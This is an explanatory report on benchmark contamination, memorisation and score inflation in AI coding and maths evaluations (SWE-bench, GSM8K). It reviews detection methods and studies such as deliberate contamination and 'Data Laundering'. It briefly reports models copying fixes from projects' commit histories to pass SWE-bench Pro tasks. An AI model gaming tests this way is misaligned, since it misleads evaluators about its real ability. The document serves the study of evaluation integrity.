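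The published examples differ quite a bit in what they prove. For django-11451, GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task ID and part of the issue's title, which says that Django's login code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and proposed the line `if username is None or password is None`, followed by a return. OpenAI calls this the exact human fix. The line matches word for word, including the password check, which the hint didn't mention, but GPT-5.2 put it in the wrong place. Some websites log people in by another field, such as an email address, and Django copies that field into `username` near the start of the function. The human fix runs its check after that step, while GPT-5.2's version runs it before, so it would reject those users' logins. GPT-5.2 labelled the patch approximate. It clearly remembered something about the fix, but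 its patch would have broken working code.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment from the astronomy library Astropy and the four lines of code beneath it, and OpenAI presents this as recall of the fix. But the fix was to delete those lines, so any agent attempting the task can read them in the unfixed repository. The quotation proves that Opus 4.5 trained on Astropy's code, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had seen the fix.

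Gemini 3 Flash showed the clearest evidence of memorization. Given only the task ID, it reproduced details of the issue, the lines changed by the fix, and their line numbers in the file. It very likely trained on the issue and the fix, or on a copy of them.

The probe can show that a model has seen material about a particular task, but not how much that exposure raises its score on the whole benchmark. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced a strong result. A model might recite a fix after 15 turns of prompting but never use it during a normal test. It might also have solved the bug without having seen the fix, particularly when the fix is one line long. A model that recites nothing may still have learned roughly where in Django a certain kind of bug tends to be, which could help it on the test. OpenAI says models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in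 training, but it gives no figures.

### How much of the score comes from memory

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts break each issue into pieces and show them one at a time, from vague to specific, to a model that had no access to the repository. The experts looked for correct details that hadn't yet appeared in the prompt. Every model tested produced such details on more than 65% of Verified tasks, and reproduced lines of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%.

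The larger figure should be read with some caution, because naming the right file or function counts as evidence, and a model can often guess those. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) is useful on this point.

*Cross-Context Verification* summarises an earlier experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which models named the right file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% for files from outside it. If models do that well on unfamiliar material, a correct file path alone is weak evidence of memorisation.

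Chen and colleagues then tried to measure how much this familiarity helped. They put a translation layer between the agent and the repository. The layer changed the names the agent saw, so that Django's `QuerySet` might appear everywhere as `LedgerSuite`, and restored the real names in the agent's commands. They also reworded the issue, reordered functions within files and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behavior. When they altered the code, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

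| Model and tasks | Original repository | Disguised repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the 300 Verified tasks with the most evidence of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

The new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by two at most. This fits somewhat better with models being familiar with Django's code than with models recognising an issue and recalling its fix. More than 80% of the extra actions in the disguised repositories involved finding and reading code and trying things out. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one to produce the same patch.

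Knowing Django well is a real skill that employers who use Django would pay for, but it won't help much with a company's private code. The lower scores are probably the better guide to how a model will do on that code.

The last row of the table is weak evidence that the disguise doesn't simply make tasks harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 newer tasks, so losing the same proportion as on Verified would have meant losing four or five tasks. Chen and colleagues also ran this check on only one model.

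*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed the tasks a model had probably seen, without altering the rest. It counted a task as contaminated if the model could complete rare snippets from the task's project, which suggests it had trained on that project, and if the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Without those tasks, the scores of the ten best entries on Verified fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. On tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%.

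The effect has shrunk quickly, from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for models from 2025. For a model that scores 75%, a 5.2% fall is about four points. Wu and colleagues conclude that Verified still reflects real progress despite the contamination. Some of their clean tasks may still be contaminated, though. Most of the fixes are older than the models, so a task usually counts as clean because someone later removed or rewrote the fix, which could still have been in the model's training data through an old copy of the project. Code that maintainers keep rewriting may also be harder to repair, regardless of contamination.

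Most of the score remains after accounting for either study's findings. A model that scores 73% in the original repositories and 67% in disguised ones can clearly fix bugs. But that six-point drop is as large as the entire gain in the best score over the half-year before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

A model can get the answer from the task itself as well as from memory. Aleithan and colleagues, whose work *Cross-Context Verification* also cites, manually reviewed successful patches and found that for about a third of them, the solution was already in the issue text or comments.

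### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks than Verified, and 731 of them are public. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* credits the benchmark to the company Scale AI. OpenAI ran its contamination checks on Pro before recommending it in February 2026. The checks found some recall, but less often and in less detail than on Verified, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

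The objections came within a day. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 random tasks that used Claude's analysis. The most common fault was a test that barely checked the requested change. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, people with an invitation should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. In a task from a project called flipt, a programmer had written the operator "is not one of" so that it did the same as "is one of". The tests were written before anyone noticed the mistake, so they require the answer "false" when checking whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, and a model that correctly answers "true" fails.

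Scores rose anyway, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for every task and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents repeatedly explored each repository and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

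The two counts are not fully independent, because both start from the same 286 tasks. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so neither count includes faults that the filter missed. They could also see the automated analysis, although OpenAI asked them to form their own view first.

### Why 70% is not a strict limit

Some faults in broken tasks lower scores and others raise them, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, honest scores are not necessarily capped at 70%. Overly strict tests and vague or misleading prompts make good solutions fail. Low-coverage tests, like the ones for NodeBB, raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass.

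The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in the low-coverage group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Without those tasks, the agents flagged 23.3% of the benchmark and the engineers 24.7%. The two counts are therefore quite close for tasks that could fail a good solution, and most of the difference between them comes from tasks with weak tests. On these figures, the highest score for a solver without inside knowledge would be around 75% to 77%.

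The best score of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, is still above that. Even a model that passed all the other tasks must have passed between 26 and 36 of those with strict tests or bad prompts. Some of these were probably hard but passable by following the project's conventions or guessing well. For others, the model may have remembered the fix or copied it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after catching models copying fixes from the projects' commit histories.

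A single correction to the score won't solve this, because subtracting points for weak tests and adding points for strict ones would require knowing which tasks each model passed and why.

### What developers admit in footnotes

AI companies have known about the memorization problem for some time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) put an asterisk beside its SWE-bench Pro results, with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". The caveat was true, but it also suited OpenAI, because GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% against 64.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

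Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports in a footnote that Opus 4.7 keeps its lead over Opus 4.6 when problems that Anthropic's screens flagged as possibly memorized are excluded from Verified, Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. It doesn't give the number of excluded problems or the resulting scores. Anthropic gave more detail for Mythos Preview. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, looking for copied code and distinctive comments and ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If any model's patch looked suspicious, Anthropic dropped that problem for all of them. At its main threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the problems, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

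This is decent evidence that Mythos Preview is the better programmer. It is weaker evidence about either model's absolute score, because two models from one company may well have trained on much of the same data. Screens of this kind also depend on the wording of a patch. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, includes a similar check. On its test-writing tasks, passing solutions from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had similarity scores of only 0.10 and 0.08 with the human versions, where 1 means identical. Scores that low rule out word-for-word copying, but the check wouldn't catch a model that remembered a parameter name like `edit_only` and wrote the rest itself.

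### Ganhotra's audit trail

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that these admissions should not be confined to footnotes and proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also report a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

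Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director has no way of knowing that the model may have solved some of the tasks from memory, or that the company behind the benchmark no longer endorses it.

OpenAI's two 2026 audits fall short of this standard because the company published its totals but not its verdict on each task. Nobody else can recalculate a model's score without the faulty tasks or check whether the engineers were too strict. OpenAI did better in 2024, when it released all of its reviewers' annotations and the instructions they followed.

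Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, about which outsiders have even less information. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI says the median task would take a person about 20 hours, but Ganhotra points out that it discloses nothing about how the tasks were checked and gives no results for other companies' models.

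Publishing the unstated details that tests require also reveals answers, and the next generation of models will train on them. For example, OpenAI's explanation of pylint-4551 includes the required function name, `get_annotation`, so a model trained on that explanation can learn the name. OpenAI suggests putting benchmark data behind passwords and adding canary strings, unique markers that let developers find the data and filter it out of training sets. An audit trail would need the same protection, or would have to cover only tasks that are no longer in use.

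OpenAI also suggests having experienced programmers write new tasks instead of collecting them from old pull requests, whose tests were only meant to check one particular change. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) did this with 100 tasks across 87 open-source projects. Before release, each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and none to the untouched code. Nearly half of the tasks also come with trial patches that the grader has to sort correctly. Some are correct but different from the reference, and others are lazy or written to fool the grader. This should catch narrow tests like pylint's, which reject correct patches, and weak tests like NodeBB's, which accept bad ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Pigott published 24 of the tasks and withheld the other 76.

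## GSM8K: training on material that resembles the test

Withholding a benchmark's tasks stops a model from remembering the answers, but the model may still have practised on thousands of similar tasks. Researchers have studied the effects of this practice closely with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021. People wrote its roughly 8,800 problems, and *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) gives the split as 7,400 for training and 1,300 for testing. Each problem takes some steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the answer is a positive whole number. The strongest models now solve nearly all of the problems, so GSM8K no longer shows which of these models is better. But the problems are short and easy to mark, so they are easy to copy, reword and imitate in experiments.

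In the first test question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. A model could have trained on that exact question, on a rewording that keeps the ducks and the numbers, or on a new question of the same kind, such as one about a baker who makes 20 loaves, keeps five and sells the rest for $3 each. The copy and the rewording reveal the answer to the test question. The baker question teaches only how to solve it, but may also teach habits that work only on GSM8K.

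### Copied questions

A tiny model can get a near-perfect score on a benchmark if it has trained on the test questions. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of BART, an older language model, on the test sets of nine of the ten benchmarks in the HELM-lite collection. The models had between 23 million and 139 million parameters. They scored between 98.0% and 99.4% on GSM8K, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 95.6%. All three scored zero on OpenBookQA, the science quiz left out of their training. Guessing among its four options would have earned about 25%, so the models probably weren't producing answers in the right form.

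That was a deliberate worst case, but a released model shows some of the same signs. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base some solved examples and the question about Janet's ducks, and let it keep writing after its answer. It wrote the next two test questions, about a robe and a house, with their worked solutions. Over many such runs, it reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, counting only complete questions with the correct final answer.

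Qin and colleagues then recalculated ERNIE's score with every reproduced question marked wrong, and it fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. Most of the fall comes from the marking rule, which left only 19.9% of the questions eligible for credit. ERNIE solved about 86% of those questions and about 92% of the ones it could reproduce. That gap is only about six points, even though the model had almost certainly trained on the test. The true effect of that training could be larger, because ERNIE may also have trained on questions it didn't reproduce.

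The gain from training on test material depends on how much of it the training data contains. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on data with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a French-English model that was deliberately contaminated late in training. Benchmark data had to make up 16% of the mix for the model to match the overall scores of Qwen-2-7B, a respectable model of the time.

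Adding a few copies of a test to the fine-tuning data can raise a model's score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. The same model averaged 42.5% when fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% when fine-tuned on 1.2 million. The benchmark copies therefore gave more than half the gain that came from the much larger clean dataset.

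### Reworded questions and new ones

Rewording test questions removes little of the benefit of training on them. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, cites a 2023 experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters trained on rephrased or translated test questions and matched far larger models. In the *LeakScale* (2026) experiments, researchers changed the wording or structure of the task instead, and models that had seen material about it still did better. So some of a model's score on a reworded benchmark may still come from having seen the original.

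New questions that resemble GSM8K's are cheap to produce. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5-turbo to write such problems, with solutions in Python. The full set came to 1.8 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and would have cost about $3,600 at commercial prices. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this set scored 81.5% on GSM8K when a second model chose among its answers. That was very high for a model of its size, but the score alone doesn't show how much mathematics the model had learned.

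In 2024, Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems matched to GSM8K in difficulty, without help from language models. It wanted to find out how much models depended on the published questions. The worst-affected models did 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Scale Labs, its research arm, found that almost every Phi and Mistral model did better on GSM8K, while many other models did equally well on both. Those other models may have reasoned well enough to handle new questions even if they had seen the old ones, or their developers may have been more careful about contamination.

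GSM1k detects when a model has memorised the published questions, but it is much less likely to detect training on millions of imitations, because that training should raise the model's GSM1k score too.

### Six checks for contamination

In its recall probe on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI questioned a model about particular tasks. Most other checks compare texts, probabilities or scores.

| Check | What it needs | What it misses |
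|---|---|---|
| Word-sequence overlap | The training data | Rewordings, translations and new questions of the same kind |
| Embedding similarity | The training data, and a person or model to judge the matches | Matches below the cut-off, and practice that works through a different subject |
| Canary string | A marker in every copy of the benchmark | Copies that have lost the marker |
| Likelihood test | The model's probabilities, and similar text that it has never seen | Exposure too weak to change the probabilities |
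| Question order | The model's probabilities, and the published order | Questions that were shuffled or scattered through the training data |
| Before and after the cutoff | The date when the training data ends, and newer tasks of equal difficulty | Practice that helps equally with old and new tasks |

Developers usually filter test questions out of training data by checking for word-sequence overlap. A program finds long runs of words that a training document shares with a test question, and the developers delete the matches. This is fast enough for an enormous dataset, but it only works if they apply it to all the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, all of which is public. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark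 Olmo 3's developers had used to evaluate the model. The copies were in the reinforcement learning data, even though the developers had tried to remove benchmark material.

To catch rewordings, a developer can compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The standard comparison is cosine similarity,

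cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A high value may only mean that two texts share a topic, so someone has to check the matches. With a language model as the judge, Spiesberger and colleagues found an equivalent training example for 77.5% of the problems they used from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. The CodeForces figure fell to 28.4% when they checked only the closest match for each problem instead of the closest hundred. They had embedded only 1% of the data from the main phase of training, so the real figure is probably higher.

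Nvidia uses a similar procedure on its own data. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it compared every example from the later stages of training with the questions in 30 benchmarks, using two measures of similarity, and had a language model judge the closest pairs. It then removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the total. Those examples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of those checked, so the low percentage is not very reassuring.

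A canary string helps developers filter their training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that it can also reveal contamination later, if a finished model can reproduce it. But anyone can paste a question from a benchmark like GSM8K into a forum post or worksheet without the string, and neither method would detect that copy.

Likelihood tests need no access to the training data. A language model gives each next word a probability, and a tester can average the logarithms over a question of n words:

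(1/n) Σ log p(word i | the words before it)

A surprisingly high average suggests that the model has seen the question. A simpler test is to give the model the start of a question and see how it continues. For example, one GSM8K problem contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age", and a model that continues "Jerica is" with "twice Louis' age" has very likely memorized the problem.

It is hard to decide what counts as surprisingly high, because a plainly worded problem is predictable even to a model that has never seen it. A tester therefore needs similar text for comparison that the model has definitely never seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that, with such text, one method could still detect training on a set as small as a typical benchmark. But no method in that study could reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. This matters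 for GSM8K because models may train on its 7,400 training problems but not on its 1,300 test problems.

The question-order test doesn't need unseen text. A model that was never trained on the test file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to other orders. The tester computes the probability of the whole file in its published order and in many shuffled orders. Suppose only 9 of 999 shuffles are at least as likely as the published order. The chance of a result that extreme without contamination is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. ERNIE writing out the next questions in sequence is a cruder sign that a model saw the file. The test can provide good evidence of this, but it doesn't measure how much the score rose as a result.

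Comparing tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff comes closer to measuring the effect. Jimenez and colleagues did this for SWE-bench in 2023. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, cite findings that some models could complete half of the problems in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, from memory, but failed on benchmarks released after their cutoff. They add that such comparisons are risky when the test is small. AIME has only thirty questions, so each is worth more than three points, and two runs of the same model can differ by as much as fifteen points.

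### The Inflation Score

A model trained on millions of GSM8K imitations would pass several of these checks, and none of them measures how the imitations affected its score. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues tried to measure this directly in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a paper for ICML 2026. They trained models of several sizes under controlled conditions, adding synthetic benchmark-like data to the training data of some and the test set itself to that of others. They compared the two groups with each other and with baseline models that had neither addition.

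They also needed a second test that demanded the same ability as the benchmark but that nobody had targeted. Their Inflation Score is the amount by which the added data widens the gap between the two tests:

Inflation Score = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on the held-out test. The subscript 1 marks the model with the added data and 0 marks the baseline.

In an invented example, the baseline model scores 40% on the benchmark and 38% on the held-out test. With the added data, the same model scores 65% and 48%. The Inflation Score is (65 − 48) − (40 − 38), or 15 points, because the benchmark score rose by 25 points and the held-out score by only 10. If both had risen by 25, the Inflation Score would be zero. Subtracting the baseline gap matters because the held-out test might be slightly harder to begin with.

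Thankaraj and colleagues found that the benchmark-like data could inflate scores as much as training on the test set did. This is a serious problem for decontamination, because a developer could delete every copy and close paraphrase of a test question and still get the same inflation. Intent is also hard to judge, because a developer who generates a lot of school mathematics problems may be trying to raise a GSM8K score or may just want a model that can do school mathematics.

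### Factory-GSM and gradient similarity

To find out what the models with inflated scores had learned, Thankaraj and colleagues rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. The duck problem, to give an invented example, might become one about a machine that makes 16 bolts an hour. Three fail inspection, four go to the repair shop, and the factory sells the rest for $2 each. The arithmetic is the same, so anyone who understood the first problem should be able to solve the second. The models trained on benchmark-like data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts tied to GSM8K's usual settings and phrasing.

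A lower score on a rewritten test is convincing evidence that a model was familiar with the original only if the rewritten questions are no harder. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) found that changing only the names in GSM8K problems made models' scores vary noticeably, and that changing the numbers made them vary more. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so part of that effect may have nothing to do with familiarity.

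*GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrote GSM8K problems so that the meaning changed but the answer stayed the same, and all 14 recent models tested did worse on the rewritten problems. It then applied the method to three reasoning benchmarks of different ages. Scores fell by about 5% on one from 2022, hardly at all on one from mid-2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. If rewriting always made questions harder, scores on the newest benchmark should have fallen too. The three benchmarks differ in more than age, though, so this evidence is only suggestive.

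Models far stronger than those in most GSM8K experiments show a similar weakness. Qin and colleagues reran MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder, and both models kept most of their scores.

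Thankaraj and colleagues tried to detect training data that would inflate benchmark scores before it did so, and found gradient similarity more useful than embeddings. During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each of the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example. If a training example and a benchmark question have gradients that point in the same direction, training on the example should also improve performance on the question. The same cosine formula as before can measure this similarity, with gradients in place of embeddings.

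The two methods can disagree. The duck problem and the bolt problem are about different things, so their embeddings may be far apart, but both require a model to subtract twice and then multiply. An essay on keeping ducks could be close to the duck problem in topic without helping a model do arithmetic. Spiesberger and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the examples with embeddings closest to those of a benchmark's questions. Its score on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries to solve, went from 66.0% to between 65.3% and 68.6%. Fine-tuning on rewritten versions of the actual mysteries raised it above 85%.

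Gradient similarity still missed some cases. It also requires both the training data and the model's parameters, so it is more useful to developers than to outside auditors.

Thankaraj and colleagues also audited 46 open-weight models and saw patterns similar to those in their own training runs, which makes it less likely that the effect is limited to their experiments. But the audit is weaker evidence about causes than the experiments, because they knew exactly what their own models had trained on. A released model might do badly on unfamiliar settings for some other reason.

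### Giving every model the same practice

If nobody can find out how much each model has practised, another option is to make the amount equal. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, work first released in 2024, tried this on 56 base models, meaning models without the later training that turns them into assistants. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to mention adding question-and-answer material to their main training data. They then fitted this equation:

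accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which models start to beat chance, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage over older ones at equal training computation. On GSM8K, θ was 19 points.

Next, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics examples and tested them again. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as we would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

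The researchers confirmed this by creating the advantage themselves. They trained copies of the older models on the practice material, and the copies scored 22 points higher than the originals on GSM8K. When both groups were then trained on further practice material, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

Memorized answers can't easily explain the pattern. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no real advantage when the tester scored each possible answer by its probability. But they were 11 or 12 points ahead when the same questions appeared as multiple choice with lettered options, so they must have been better at that format.

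Giving every model equal practice before testing is a fair way to choose a base model for further training. It shows which models benefit most from practice, but it erases differences in what they could already do. Those differences matter to people who want to use a model as it is, which includes most leaderboard readers. The method also requires access to each model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most of the leading commercial models.

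### Practice data from Chatbot Arena

Some developers get better practice material than others. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. A developer that receives data from the Arena can see what users ask there. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that the two providers with the most data had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the total, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

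The researchers estimated that even limited extra Arena data could improve results on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of questions, by up to 112% in relative terms. At that upper limit, a model that had won 20% of its comparisons would win about 42%. The gain is on Arena-style questions, so a model could achieve it by becoming more helpful to the sort of people who vote there, or by picking up a style they like.

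The same study found that some providers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score, which distorts scores without any learning. One provider tested 27 versions before a release. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the true level. Fresh questions would quickly expose this luck, but they wouldn't remove the benefit of training on Arena data.

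### When practice is ordinary learning

Practising with past papers is an accepted way to prepare for an exam, and GSM8K comes with 7,400 problems for training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise say that training on the test task is not malpractice. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there. The organisers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and it became a normal way to prepare.

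Spiesberger and colleagues consider a bolder version of the argument, that if developers can bring every common task into the training data, it may not matter whether models can handle anything else. They reply that developers should then say openly that they are doing this, and that it's unclear whether even very thorough practice would be as useful as real generalization. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI competitions, sets a higher standard, under which a model generalizes only if it does well on tasks entirely new to it.

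A model that gets better at word problems by practising them has learned something, just as a pupil would, and its GSM8K score is a fair measure of its skill at such problems. Whether the score also supports a claim about mathematical reasoning depends on how far the improvement extends. Comparing a model trained with the practice to one trained without it can test this.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, using either the exact questions or reworded ones, with solutions written by a stronger model. They then tested it on the half it had trained on, the other half, and a different benchmark in the same field. The different benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, and for MBPP it was HumanEval, another set of Python exercises.

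| Benchmark and practice | Practised half | Other half | Different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no practice | 66.0% (whole test) | 66.0% (whole test) | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact questions | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MBPP, no practice | 46.4% (whole test) | 46.4% (whole test) | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact questions | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworded questions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Training on the exact MBPP questions mostly produced memorization, since the score rose by 17 points on the practised half and barely moved on the other. Training on MuSR made the model better at MuSR mysteries it hadn't seen, but not at TrueDetective. The results from the reworded MBPP questions look most like ordinary learning. Scores on the practised half rose by less than they did with the exact questions, but they also rose on the other half and on HumanEval. The MBPP figures are noisy, and the two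 halves differed by about six points even where they should have matched, so the 12-point rise on HumanEval needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The MuSR rows also show a weakness in the Inflation Score, which depends heavily on the choice of held-out test. With the other half of MuSR as the held-out test, the score is 21.9 − 21.3, or 0.6 points, and the practice looks like real learning. With TrueDetective, it is 21.9 − (−0.6), or 22.5 points, and nearly all of the gain counts as inflation. Both calculations are correct, but the first applies to claims about MuSR-style mysteries and the second to claims about solving mysteries in general.

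This may also explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. *CleanScore* reanalyses 74 copies of a Llama 2 model that other researchers had contaminated to different degrees on GSM8K and three other benchmarks. Its measure of inflation was 0.187 for models trained on the test set but −0.012, effectively zero, for models trained only on the legitimate training questions. Thankaraj and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on data without any test questions could inflate scores as much as training on the test set. Synthetic imitations may be narrower than the questions in an official training set, or the two teams' comparison tests may differ in how closely they resemble the benchmark. Researchers could largely decide between these explanations by training one model on the official GSM8K training problems and another on the same number of synthetic imitations, then testing both on GSM1k,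 Factory-GSM and an unrelated set of mathematics problems.

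## Small models trained on a stronger model's answers

Much benchmark-like training data now comes from other models, as the TinyGSM problems did. A student model trained on such data may score high because it has picked up some of its teacher's ability. But researchers have also produced students that learned little more than the teacher's writing style, and one that learned the test's answers.

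### Confident answers, wrong facts

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The results looked so good that the makers of one model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitations, starting from models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of data. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

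The benchmark results were very different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The smaller model didn't improve on tests of general knowledge or programming either, and adding more conversations didn't help.

The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. In one example, the student explains the difference between two machine-learning algorithms in a tidy, confident list in which every point is wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject could easily prefer that answer.

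Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues took ten examples from Natural Questions, had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style, and trained the 13-billion-parameter model on those. Its score rose from 20 to 27, which closed most of the gap to ChatGPT. Six thousand trivia answers cover very few of the facts the benchmark tests, so the model probably learned mainly to give answers in the short form the benchmark uses, drawing on facts it already had. This fits the researchers' view that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training and that light fine-tuning helps bring it out.

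### How a student learned answers it never saw

A student can also learn test answers that appear nowhere in its training data. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2025) showed this with a two-layer version of BERT, an early language model, which is far too small for graduate-level science. The method's three stages are named after the stages of money laundering.

In the first stage, placement, they trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA Diamond, until it scored 95%. In the second, layering, they trained a fresh two-layer student on 20,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The student never saw GPQA. It learned from a weighted mixture of two errors:

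student's error = (1 − α) × error against the correct answers + α × error against the teacher's scores

The teacher's scores are the raw numbers it gives to each answer option, and α sets how much they count. In the third stage, integration, the researchers tested the student on GPQA. With α at 1, so that only the teacher's scores counted, the student averaged 73.9% over three runs and reached almost 75% in a single run. GPT-4o scored 50.6% and OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3%. With α at 0, the same student scored 25.8%, about what random guessing among four options would give. Raising α to just 0.1 increased its score to 48.5%.

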